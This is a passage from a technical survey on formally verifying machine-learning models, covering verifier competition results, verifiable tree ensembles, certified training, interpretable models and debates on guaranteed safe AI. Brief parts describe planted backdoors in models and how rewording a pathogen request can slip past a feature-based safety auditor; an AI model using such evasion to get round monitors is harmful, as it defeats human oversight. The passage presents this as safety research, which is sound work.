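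The main track had 3,373 queries about 467 networks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 (92%), followed by PyRAT with 2,679 (79%) and NeuralSAT with 2,637 (78%). Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months using Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

The difficulty varies greatly between sets of queries:

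| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per query | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Encoded 3-SAT formulas | up to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | about 100 seconds | 100 of 100 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
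| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |

When Katz and colleagues verified the collision-avoidance networks in 2017, their checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 queries on these networks within the time limit, and α,β-CROWN takes about two seconds for many of them. The bound on the number of linear regions in each network is still $2 \times 10^{38}$. Branch and bound avoids listing these regions because a single bound on the network's output can cover an enormous number of them at once.

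The overall success rate of 94% is not an estimate of performance on queries from real applications. The participants chose the main track by vote, and many of them tuned their tools to each set of queries. The team behind α,β-CROWN also proposed several of the sets. Some image sets, however, were harder than a random sample because their proposers removed queries that a simple relaxation could prove.

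### Which queries are easy

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer, but α,β-CROWN proved every VGG-16 query and left 77 of the transformer queries unresolved. In some of the VGG-16 queries, only one pixel can change, which probably leaves most units stable. The transformers combine several kinds of nonlinear operation, including softmax attention, and each loosens the verifier's bounds.

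The number of unstable units is a better guide. One set of queries comes from ReluSplitter, a tool that makes networks harder to verify without changing what they compute, by turning stable units into unstable ones. For example, suppose a unit's weighted sum $s$ always lies between 2 and 4. The unit then simply outputs $s$, but so does the expression

$$\text{ReLU}(s - 3) - \text{ReLU}(3 - s) + 3,$$

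which has two unstable units. SuperSimple, a tool that looks for counterexamples and then tries relaxations without any splitting, solved only 52 of the 120 queries in this set. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved them all.

Over the whole main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while the winner found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. Most counterexamples are therefore easy to find, while most proofs need splitting or tighter bounds. However, the counterexamples that are hard to find matter for safety. In a set of 60 queries, some with counterexamples deliberately hidden from the usual search methods, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and SuperSimple found none.

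The competition also includes networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all 100 queries. This doesn't conflict with the theory, because SAT solvers also handle random formulas of this size easily. Two other tools, NNV and n2v, found counterexamples for all 50 satisfiable formulas but could not prove their absence for any of the 50 unsatisfiable ones, so the difference between NP and coNP is visible even at this size.

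Hard queries also arise from ordinary image classifiers. Before the competition, one of its organisers ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness queries about six networks trained to be easier to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, it timed out on 5% of all queries and on 14% of those about one network. Soltanalian proved that hard networks remain hard even after random noise is added to their weights, so the good results elsewhere must depend on which networks and input sets people choose to check.

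### Wrong answers from sound methods

Software based on a sound method can still have bugs. The organisers penalised 94 of NeuralSAT's answers and one of α,β-CROWN's for being wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. They also penalised 955 answers from Agate, a new tool, whose developer partly attributes the penalties to a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

To allow for rounding errors, earlier competitions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the stated input set, so one tool could prove a property, another refute it, and both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has had to meet the query's input conditions exactly. In the long term, the organisers want tools to supply a proof with every "safe" verdict, as in proof-carrying code.

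### Measured times for tree ensembles

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* reports steep growth in verification time, based on tests of the integer-programming method on random forests with 5 to 125 trees of depth 3 to 9. Using a tenth of the trees made the search for a suitable $\varepsilon$ between 10 and over 1,000 times as fast. Cubic growth would also make the search take 1,000 times as long with ten times as many trees, so these measurements don't establish that the growth is exponential.

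In a separate experiment with eight training methods and six datasets, verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds. For each dataset, models from the slowest method took about 100 times as long to verify as models from the fastest. Boosted trees were about ten times as fast to verify as most random forests. It is unclear how much of this difference is due to the structure of boosted trees, because the number and depth of the trees were also tuned separately for each method.

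These times are from an exact general-purpose solver. The approximate version of Veritas and the graph method described earlier can be much faster, so it is often practical to check ensembles of up to a few hundred trees, at least for robustness near a given input.

### The distance to language models

The competition comes closest to language with its sentence filters, which are meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model converts each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden units then classifies them. The verifier checks only this small network, on a box that contains the numbers for a sentence and several rewordings of it. A proof therefore covers neither the language model nor any rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

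Researchers have so far verified only individual parts of language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) take each layer of GPT-2 separately and check how far a simpler network used to interpret that layer can deviate from it when synonyms replace words in a sentence. Existing verifiers can't handle the whole model because the bounds become too loose over successive layers.

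Ladner and Althoff suggest combining the separate checks, which would work if every possible output of one block of layers lay inside the set of inputs already checked for the next block. In their experiments, the checked set for one of the middle layers was about five times too small. Replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21% of cases, so even a perfect verifier would often find counterexamples to robustness.

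Current models are much larger than the competition's vision transformers. Moonshot's Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, over ten million times as many. The queries that matter for safety also cover much more than a small box around one input. A user might want to know whether any text of up to 1,000 words would make the model give dangerous instructions. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only run the model would have to try every such text in the worst case. A verifier that uses the model's weights might avoid this, but it would need bounds that stay tight across all these texts.

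## Training models so that they can be checked quickly

The verifiers in the previous section work on models that have already been trained. A developer who has not trained the model yet can instead restrict training to a class of models that are easy to check. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, call this verifiable learning. For tree ensembles that vote, their restriction makes exact robustness checks almost as fast as reading the model. Similar ideas exist for neural networks, mostly with weaker guarantees.

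### Keeping thresholds apart

An attack on one tree of an ensemble can undo an attack on another. Suppose three trees test only feature $x_1$, with thresholds 10, 12 and 17, and an attacker may change each feature by at most $k = 2$. At $x_1 = 11$, all three trees vote "accept". Lowering $x_1$ to 10 flips the tree with threshold 10, and raising it above 12 flips the tree with threshold 12, but no single value does both, and the attacker cannot raise $x_1$ as far as 17. The ensemble is therefore robust at this point, although two of its trees are not.

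Calzavara and colleagues rule out such conflicts. They call an ensemble large-spread if any two thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than $2k$ apart. An attacker can move a feature only between $x_i - k$ and $x_i + k$, an interval of length $2k$, so the feature can cross thresholds in at most one tree. The smallest attacks on different trees therefore change different features, and the attacker can combine them without conflict.

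In the example, the thresholds 12 and 17 are far enough apart, but 10 and 12 are not. Replacing the tree with threshold 10 with one that accepts when $x_2 > 4$ makes the ensemble large-spread. At the point (11, 5.5), raising $x_1$ by just over 1 flips the tree with threshold 12, and lowering $x_2$ by 1.5 flips the new tree. Together, these changes flip two of the three votes. Their size under the maximum norm is 1.5, which is within the budget, so the ensemble is not robust. Under $L_1$ their size is just over 2.5, which exceeds the budget, so the ensemble is robust.

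For $m$ trees (an odd number) with $N$ nodes in total, the verifier works as follows:

1. Traverse each tree once to find the size of the smallest change that flips its vote. This takes time $O(N)$ for all trees together.
2. If a majority of the trees can flip, sort these sizes, which takes time $O(m \log m)$.
3. Combine the $(m+1)/2$ smallest sizes and compare the result with $k$.

Under the maximum norm, the combined size is the largest of the individual sizes $c_1, c_2, \dots$, and under the other $L_p$ norms it is $(c_1^p + c_2^p + \dots)^{1/p}$. Every vote counts the same, so the attacker always does best by flipping the votes that take the smallest changes to flip. The whole check takes time $O(N + m \log m)$. An ensemble of 101 trees of depth 6 has at most 12,827 nodes, but about $10^{182}$ ways to choose one leaf per tree.

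The restriction helps only with input changes of up to $k$. If $k$ is small, finding a counterexample anywhere in the input space is still NP-complete. The clause trees from the 3-SAT reduction can use a different threshold for the same variable in each clause, above 0.5 if the clause contains the variable and below 0.5 if it contains its negation. An input that makes every clause true then rounds to a satisfying assignment.

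A larger $k$ covers more attacks but leaves less room for thresholds. If a feature runs from 0 to 1, at most 34 trees can test it when $k = 0.015$ and at most three when $k = 0.2$, the distance Chen and colleagues used on MNIST.

### What the restriction costs a forest

Selecting a large-spread subset of a given size from an ordinary random forest is NP-hard. This selection also failed in practice, because any two trees in the forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained had conflicting thresholds. Their algorithm therefore trains extra trees, adds them one at a time, and moves conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. If conflicts remain after a set number of attempts, it discards the tree being added.

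They compared ordinary and large-spread forests of 101 trees on four two-class tasks. The table gives the results for the largest budget on each task. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. Some results are ranges because the verifier for ordinary forests ran out of time on some inputs.

| Task | $k$ | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Certified, ordinary | Certified, large-spread |
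|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirt or dress (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Digit 2 or 6 (MNIST) | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Malware (REWEMA) | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam (Webspam) | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

On the malware task, the 101 large-spread trees reach 88% accuracy, the same as an ordinary forest of 25 shallower trees. The ordinary forests rely heavily on a few numerical features, whereas the large-spread forests use categorical features more, which small changes rarely push across a threshold. This makes the large-spread forests more robust but loses information.

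Calzavara and colleagues checked the large-spread MNIST forest on the whole test set of about 4,200 images in 129 seconds. SILVA, an exact verifier for ordinary ensembles, left 166 images undecided for the ordinary forest, even with ten minutes for each.

### Adding leaf values instead of counting votes

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) applies the large-spread restriction to boosted trees, which add up leaf values. Under the maximum norm, an attacker can then push every tree to its worst reachable leaf at the same time, so the verifier can add up those leaf values in time $O(N)$. This sum is exact for a large-spread ensemble, while for ordinary ensembles it is the fast but incomplete bound that Andriushchenko and Hein use in training.

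Checking large-spread ensembles that sum leaf values is still NP-hard under $L_p$ norms with finite $p \ge 1$. Calzavara and colleagues prove this by a reduction from Subset Sum, which asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a target. The Knapsack reduction by Wang and colleagues already implied it, because each stump in their ensemble tests a different feature, which makes the ensemble large-spread. Voting avoids the difficulty because every flipped tree contributes equally, whereas with leaf values the attacker has to weigh the size of each change against its effect.

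Calzavara and colleagues' algorithm solves the problem in polynomial time for $L_0$, the number of changed features. It fills in a table with the largest effect the attacker can achieve on the first $i$ trees for each budget, and the budget never needs to exceed the number of features. They also state that this case is NP-hard, but their proof builds a tree with $s$ tests for each number $s$ in the list, which takes exponential time if the numbers have many digits.

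For the other norms, the algorithm first converts distances to whole numbers of small steps. Its running time is pseudo-polynomial: it grows with the number of steps in the budget, and therefore exponentially with the number of digits in that number. Rounding distances down and the budget up keeps the algorithm fast and sound, but it may fail to verify some robust inputs.

The boosted ensembles lost much less accuracy than the forests. Under the maximum norm, they matched ordinary boosted trees on all three tasks, with accuracies of 97% on Fashion-MNIST and 99% on both MNIST and Webspam. Ensembles restricted for $L_0$ or $L_1$ lost at most three percentage points. Calzavara and colleagues suggest that boosting helps because each new tree makes up for the weaknesses of earlier ones.

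Checking 500 Webspam inputs at $k = 0.0008$ took 4 seconds, compared with 2,142 seconds for an ordinary ensemble of the same size. On MNIST, however, SILVA checked ordinary ensembles just as fast or faster, so they are sometimes easy to check too.

### Training a network for its verifier

An exact verifier for ReLU networks only has to split on units that are unstable on the query box. If only 20 of a network's 300 units are unstable on a box, the verifier has at most about a million activation patterns to check instead of $2^{300}$. In 2019, Xiao and colleagues proposed penalising unstable units during training, but the penalty does not guarantee that few units are unstable on any particular box. Calzavara and colleagues therefore distinguish their approach, which provably lowers the complexity, from methods that only make verification faster in practice.

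Certified training goes further and includes a verifier's bounds in the training objective. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) puts interval arithmetic at the core of all recent leading methods. If the inputs to a layer lie in a box with centre $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, and the layer has weights $W$ and biases $b$, its weighted sums lie in a box with

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

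where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Computing these bounds takes about twice as much work as running the network.

Training then reduces the worst loss that the bounds allow, usually alongside the loss on unchanged or attacked inputs. Interval bounds are loose when the contributions of different units cancel, as in the alarm network from the first section. The training objective penalises such cancellations, so a crude verifier can succeed on the resulting network. Each proof covers one box of inputs. Where the intervals are too loose, researchers still need an exact verifier.

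In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) re-evaluated four such methods, with 300 training runs per method and benchmark. One benchmark was CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, which the best ordinary networks classify with about 99% accuracy. For certified training, the researchers searched for networks with at least 60% accuracy on unchanged images (clean accuracy) and at least 40% certified accuracy when each colour value could change by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, they lowered these minimums to 40% and 25%.

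Better tuning raised one recent method's clean and certified accuracy by more than one percentage point each at a distance of 2/255. It raised both by about two points for another recent method on the harder Tiny ImageNet dataset at 1/255. But at 8/255, plain interval training from 2019 was still among the best methods, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this distance has stalled. They also found that the common practice of tuning on the test images makes results look better than they are.

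These networks still took a long time to verify. Exact checks of the best networks from a single method on CIFAR-10 took 1,585 hours in total. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 227 hours without changing which networks ranked best.

### A built-in limit on sensitivity

A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than $L$ times as far as its input. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this gives a robustness proof from a single run of a classifier. If the highest class score exceeds the second highest by a margin $M$, the decision stays the same for every change whose straight-line length is below

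$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The factor $\sqrt2$ allows for one score falling while the other rises. For $L = 1$ and scores of 3.1 and 1.7, the guaranteed radius is $1.4/\sqrt2$, or about 0.99.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that computing the smallest valid $L$ for an ordinary network is NP-hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid $L$ quickly, but it is usually far too large. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give $L = 1{,}024$, which would shrink the radius in the example to about 0.001.

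Lipschitz-bounded networks therefore keep each layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 or below. Many use orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. A penalty during training makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Developers can guarantee the limit by computing the weights with a formula that always produces a suitable matrix, or by restricting each training step to orthogonal matrices.

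The guaranteed radius may be much smaller than the true distance to the nearest counterexample. A network also needs large margins for its guarantees to be useful, so training has to encourage them. Brau and colleagues point out that standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, because they multiply inputs together. Modified versions exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

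In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with up to two billion parameters, using neither attention nor convolutions. The networks mix information between neighbouring image positions by shifting features from one to the next, which preserves vector lengths. The table compares them with earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks at a radius of 36/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, this radius allows a change of 36 brightness levels in one colour value, or about two thirds of a level in each of the 3,072 values.

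| Images | Earlier network: clean | Earlier network: certified | LipNeXt: clean | LipNeXt: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 76.3% (2021) | 62.6% | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 47.8% (2021) | 34.8% | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 32.1% (2023) | 23.2% | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 45.6% (2023) | 35.0% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

None of these networks used artificially generated training images. With such images, a larger LipNeXt model reached 92.7% clean and 81.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet at a radius of 1, the best version reached only 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, still well above an earlier network's 18.8% and 14.2%.

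### Logic gates and formats that a user can check

Logic-gate networks replace weighted sums with gates that each read two bits, such as "and" or "exclusive or". The wiring is random and fixed, and training chooses the type of each gate. The network predicts the class whose output gates produce the most 1s. Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, translate such networks directly into logical formulas for a SAT solver. Because gates can encode any formula, checking is still hard in the worst case.

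Unlike the other methods in this section, this method proves properties for all possible inputs. To check fairness, for example, the solver looks for two people who differ only in ethnicity but receive different predictions, at least one of them with a confidence above a chosen level. Confidence is the predicted class's share of all the 1s in the output. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the network is fair at every confidence above that level. Predictions with lower confidence have no guarantee. The result is the confidence level above which fairness is proven, rather than a certified accuracy.

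Kresse and colleagues tested networks with three layers of 50 to 300 gates on five datasets, including income and credit records, with 7 to 16 features each. They describe the networks' accuracy as competitive. They found the required confidence level within eight hours for every network except those with more than 100 gates per layer on the credit data, which had the most features. Even those networks were tiny, so the method has not yet been shown to work on larger problems.

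A restricted format can also protect users from the company that trains a model. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a user generally cannot tell a robust model from one with a planted backdoor. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) gives a training algorithm whose output has a fixed format. The user's verifier rejects any model in another format, and any input within distance $r$ of a point that the model classifies differently. If the company used the algorithm, the verifier accepts most inputs.

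The guarantee holds if randomised algorithms are no more powerful than deterministic ones. The user still has to trust the company's claims about accuracy. Training is also impractical, because getting within about $\epsilon$ of the best perceptron's accuracy takes time that grows roughly as $d^{1/\epsilon^2}$ for $d$ features. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the exponent is about 100.

### Where accuracy is lost

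The loss of accuracy depends strongly on the task. On two-class problems with hundreds of features, boosted trees lost between zero and three percentage points. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, explain why restrictions can have little effect on accuracy. They note that many real prediction tasks have several models with nearly the same accuracy, so a developer can often choose one with other desirable properties. The malware forests show that finding such a model depends on the training method as well as the data, because a restriction can remove the features that the usual models rely on.

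The loss of accuracy is much larger on photo datasets with many classes. LipNeXt reaches 57% on ImageNet, while the best ordinary classifiers reach about 90%, often with far more training data. That gap has narrowed by about 11 percentage points since 2023. On CIFAR-10, the gap fell from about 23 points in 2021 to 14 in 2026, or to 6 with generated training images. These gains are for small changes to an image, and interval training has made little progress at 8/255.

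Some of this loss comes from making the models robust, not from making them easy to check. Networks trained to resist attacks often lose clean accuracy even when they come with no guarantee, so comparing a certified network with an ordinary one measures the combined loss from making the network robust and making its robustness provable. On the malware task, restricting the forests lowered accuracy by ten percentage points but raised certified accuracy by ten, so the restriction is a good choice only if attackers will manipulate the inputs.

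## The case for and against interpretable models as a safety strategy

The training methods in the previous section restrict a model so that a computer can check it. Some researchers want developers to build AI systems, or at least their safety-critical parts, from models that people can also read. A verifier can prove that such a model has specified properties, and a person reading it may notice faults that the specification missed. This safety strategy works only if readable models are checkable in practice and good enough to replace the large neural networks used now.

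### Rules instead of explanations

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Many explanation methods fit a simple second model to a network's outputs. The explanation is wrong wherever the two models disagree, and if they never disagreed, nobody would need the network. Rudin therefore wants people to use the simple model itself for high-stakes decisions.

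One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial formula with secret details that US courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. An algorithm that searches for short rule lists found one that was about as accurate on data from Florida:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
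3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone who reads the list can see that for some 19-year-olds the prediction depends on sex alone. A careful reader will also notice that the prediction for a woman with two prior offences changes from "no arrest" to "arrest" on her 21st birthday. A verifier could find both facts, but only if somebody asked the right questions.

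The evidence that simple models are accurate enough is strongest for data whose features are already meaningful, such as age or number of offences. Models for images and text have to learn such features themselves.

### Checking the effects instead of the model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a strategy that doesn't require the AI to be readable. In this strategy, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is correct. For example, an unreadable network could generate flight plans for a drone while a verifier checked each plan against a model of the drone's motion. The verifier would only have to analyse the plan, which is much simpler than the network.

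*Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, a method for turning the algorithm a neural network has learned into code that replaces the network. MIPS trains a small recurrent network until it solves a task perfectly, rewrites its weights in a simpler, equivalent form, and groups its internal states into clusters. In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states formed four clusters, which represent the possible values of two bits. MIPS tabulates how these bits change with each new pair of input digits, then searches for a short formula that reproduces the table.

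For the adder, MIPS recovered the usual method of adding column by column. If $c$ and $d$ are the two digits in a column and $b$ is the carry, the program outputs 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, and carries 1 if at least two of them are. In every column, therefore,

$$b + c + d = \text{output} + 2 \cdot \text{new carry}.$$

Applying this equation column by column proves that the program adds numbers of any length correctly. Michaud and colleagues verified the program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

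MIPS solved 32 of 62 small tasks, while GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30. The comparison excluded tasks that the recurrent networks had failed to learn. MIPS failed on some tasks, such as finding the most frequent digit, because the network stored a continuous quantity instead of a few distinct values. The team did the verification work for the adder by hand.

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda from a conference with more than 100 participants, includes this kind of program synthesis among its approaches to "guaranteed safety by design". It illustrates the limits of the approach with the example of a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but not one that reproduces how she recognises her mother.

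### Transformers with readable parts

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make language models themselves more readable. They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, about 999 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each unit then connects to only a few others, so people can trace the connections.

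The team chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects the opening mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string.

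Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. Gao and colleagues realised from reading the circuit that this method would fail on long lists. A nested list with two opening brackets in 100 tokens has an average of 0.02, while a flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens has an average of 0.1, so no threshold is right for both. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability whose circuits nobody had read.

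Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many individual weights have a readable role. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. The rule passes if it applies to at most half of all positions in the text, restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undoes at most 25%.

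In one of OpenAI's sparse models, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed the test reliably on fresh text. In a second sparse model the figure was about 10%, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary model of the same design. Sparse training helps considerably, but most of the nonzero weights remain unexplained. The test measures average effects, so it could miss a weight that matters only when a rare trigger appears.

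### Readable models can be hard to check

People read a model one decision or one part at a time, but a behavioural property concerns all inputs at once. The 400 small trees that encode a 3-SAT formula are therefore hard to verify even though they are easy to follow. Long rule lists are hard to verify for the same reason, although the four-line list that predicts reoffending is trivial to check.

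Sparse networks can still be hard to verify. In Soltanalian's network with four ReLU units per clause, each hidden unit reads at most three inputs. For a formula with 1,500 variables, only one in 1,000 of the possible weights between the inputs and the hidden units is nonzero. Each unit also has a clear label, such as "the second literal of clause 17 is true". Deciding whether the network's output can exceed a given threshold is still as hard as 3-SAT.

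The sparse transformers are not built to encode formulas, so they may be easier to check than models that are. But Gao and colleagues tested their circuits on examples and did not prove how they behave on all inputs. The quotation-mark circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the model. A proof would have to show that the other 32 never interfere.

Conversely, a model can be easy to check and hard to read. Without its simplification step, MIPS produced a program for adding the last five numbers in a list with lines such as

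$$b_{\text{new}} = b - c - d - e + x + 480.$$

The simplified program stores the last five numbers and adds them up. The original and simplified programs only add and subtract, so a computer can quickly prove they agree by comparing each input's coefficient in each output. Few people could see this by reading the original.

Readability helps verification most when it shows why a model works. The equation for the adder is short because the program handles one column at a time, and finding that equation from the network's weights would have been much harder.

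### Readable stand-ins for unreadable models

Current interpretability research on large language models mostly uses stand-ins for parts of the model. A sparse autoencoder, for example, reconstructs a model's internal state from a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. A transcoder reproduces the output of one block of the model. Researchers label each feature by the texts that activate it, and an auditor might block a request if a feature labelled "pathogen" is active.

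Ladner and Althoff tested how stable these features are when a sentence is reworded. In their example, a paraphrase of a request about culturing a pathogen activates features about workplace culture, so the auditor would let the request through. They compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording for nine stand-ins from five families of models. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the average overlap corresponded to about 5 of 20 features for GPT-2's autoencoder and about 14 for the most stable stand-ins. Three of the nine lost more than half of their top features on average. In the worst layer of GPT-2, about 2 of 20 remained.

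A stand-in must also be accurate, because one whose features never changed would be stable but useless. Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to bound the difference between the stand-in's output and the values it should reproduce. Retraining GPT-2's autoencoder at one layer with these bounds in the training objective reduced the proven maximum difference by about 90%. Even so, only 2 to 3 of the top 20 features could be proven to persist under the wording changes they considered.

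The true number may be higher, since the verifier's bounds are not exact. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which often changes its prediction when a synonym replaces a word, so a faithful stand-in should change its prediction too.

These findings support Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another, but they don't count against models that are readable themselves. They do matter for another idea from Gao and colleagues, who trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones and added "bridges" that translate between their internal states. Changing the quotation-mark feature in the sparse model had the expected effect on the ordinary one. But the sparse model is again a stand-in, so someone would have to show that it stays faithful to the ordinary one on unusual inputs.

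### Whether capable systems can be readable or proven safe

Sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match frontier models. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, welcomes using AI to write verified software but similarly thinks such software is not competitive enough to replace general AI.

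Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, suggests that the problem is fundamental. He conjectures that every sufficiently expressive AI system $M$ satisfies

$$C(M) \cdot S(M) \le k,$$

where $C$ is one minus the worst-case probability of error, $S$ measures how complex the sets of possible inputs and outputs are, and $k$ is a constant. The measure of scope is a poor one, however. A program that returns every text unchanged has the same possible inputs and outputs as a chatbot, and hence the same scope, but is trivial to prove correct. Floridi excludes trivial devices from the conjecture, but the example shows that $S$ doesn't measure how difficult a task is. The conjecture is also unproved, so it adds little to the practical evidence about cost.

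Many supporters of verification reply that only a small part of a system needs a proof. Floridi himself recommends this, giving the example of a car with a verified braking controller and a neural network that interprets the camera images. How much this achieves depends on whether the small part can enforce the property on its own. A verified dose limit in an infusion pump holds whatever dose a network outputs, but a verified braking controller doesn't help if the network fails to detect a pedestrian.

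Another reply is that a developer needs a proof for only one model, not a method that works for a whole class of models. If the proof fails, the developer can change the model and try again. Melo and colleagues give a very simple example, a classifier whose last step forces its confidence to lie between 0 and 1. This step works for any network, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier is right. Nobody has yet proved more demanding properties for a frontier model. The *Singapore Consensus* concludes that current techniques cannot give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave.

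### Whether anyone can write the specification

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the most serious AI risks are too complex to specify. One of his examples is misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context, and whether a chatbot's answer misinforms likewise depends on who uses it and how. A verifier would need a definition that covers all these cases.

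Dickson's other main example is a machine that makes DNA to order. Proving that it never produces anything harmful would require predicting what an unknown virus does to a human body. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered only 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

A reader of the post replied that the proposals Dickson criticises include narrower properties, such as that a machine cannot make *certain* pathogens. This property is much easier to specify. The machine could compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and reject anything too similar, and a verifier could prove that no order bypasses the comparison. The proof would be useful, but it wouldn't cover a new pathogen that resembles nothing on the list.

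A specification can also be stricter than necessary. For example, a laboratory could allow only sequences that experts have already approved. Nobody then has to define harm exactly, but the laboratory can't use any harmless sequence that the experts haven't examined. A chatbot limited to approved answers would lose most of its usefulness.

AI can now write machine-checked proofs of major results, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 (described in the first section). In 2024, Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would soon help as much with specifications and models of the world. The progress since then makes his objection matter more relative to the others, because checking a proof does not show whether the specification captures what people want.

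### From the model to the world

Even a correct proof that a system meets a good specification covers only a mathematical description of the system. Dickson's example is the Mars rover Perseverance, whose engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software. The proof couldn't cover physical faults such as a defective transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so removing every software fault would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

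Dickson also points out that users can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. This is especially hard for a chatbot on a company's servers, because users see only its answers.

Dalrymple and colleagues don't require certainty, and accept guarantees that state a probability. This makes the goal more realistic, but the probability still depends on the world model:

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{world model wrong}) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{world model right}).$$

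Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most one in a million if the world model is right. If there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important, the overall bound is just over 1%. Improving the world model would lower this bound far more than improving the proof.

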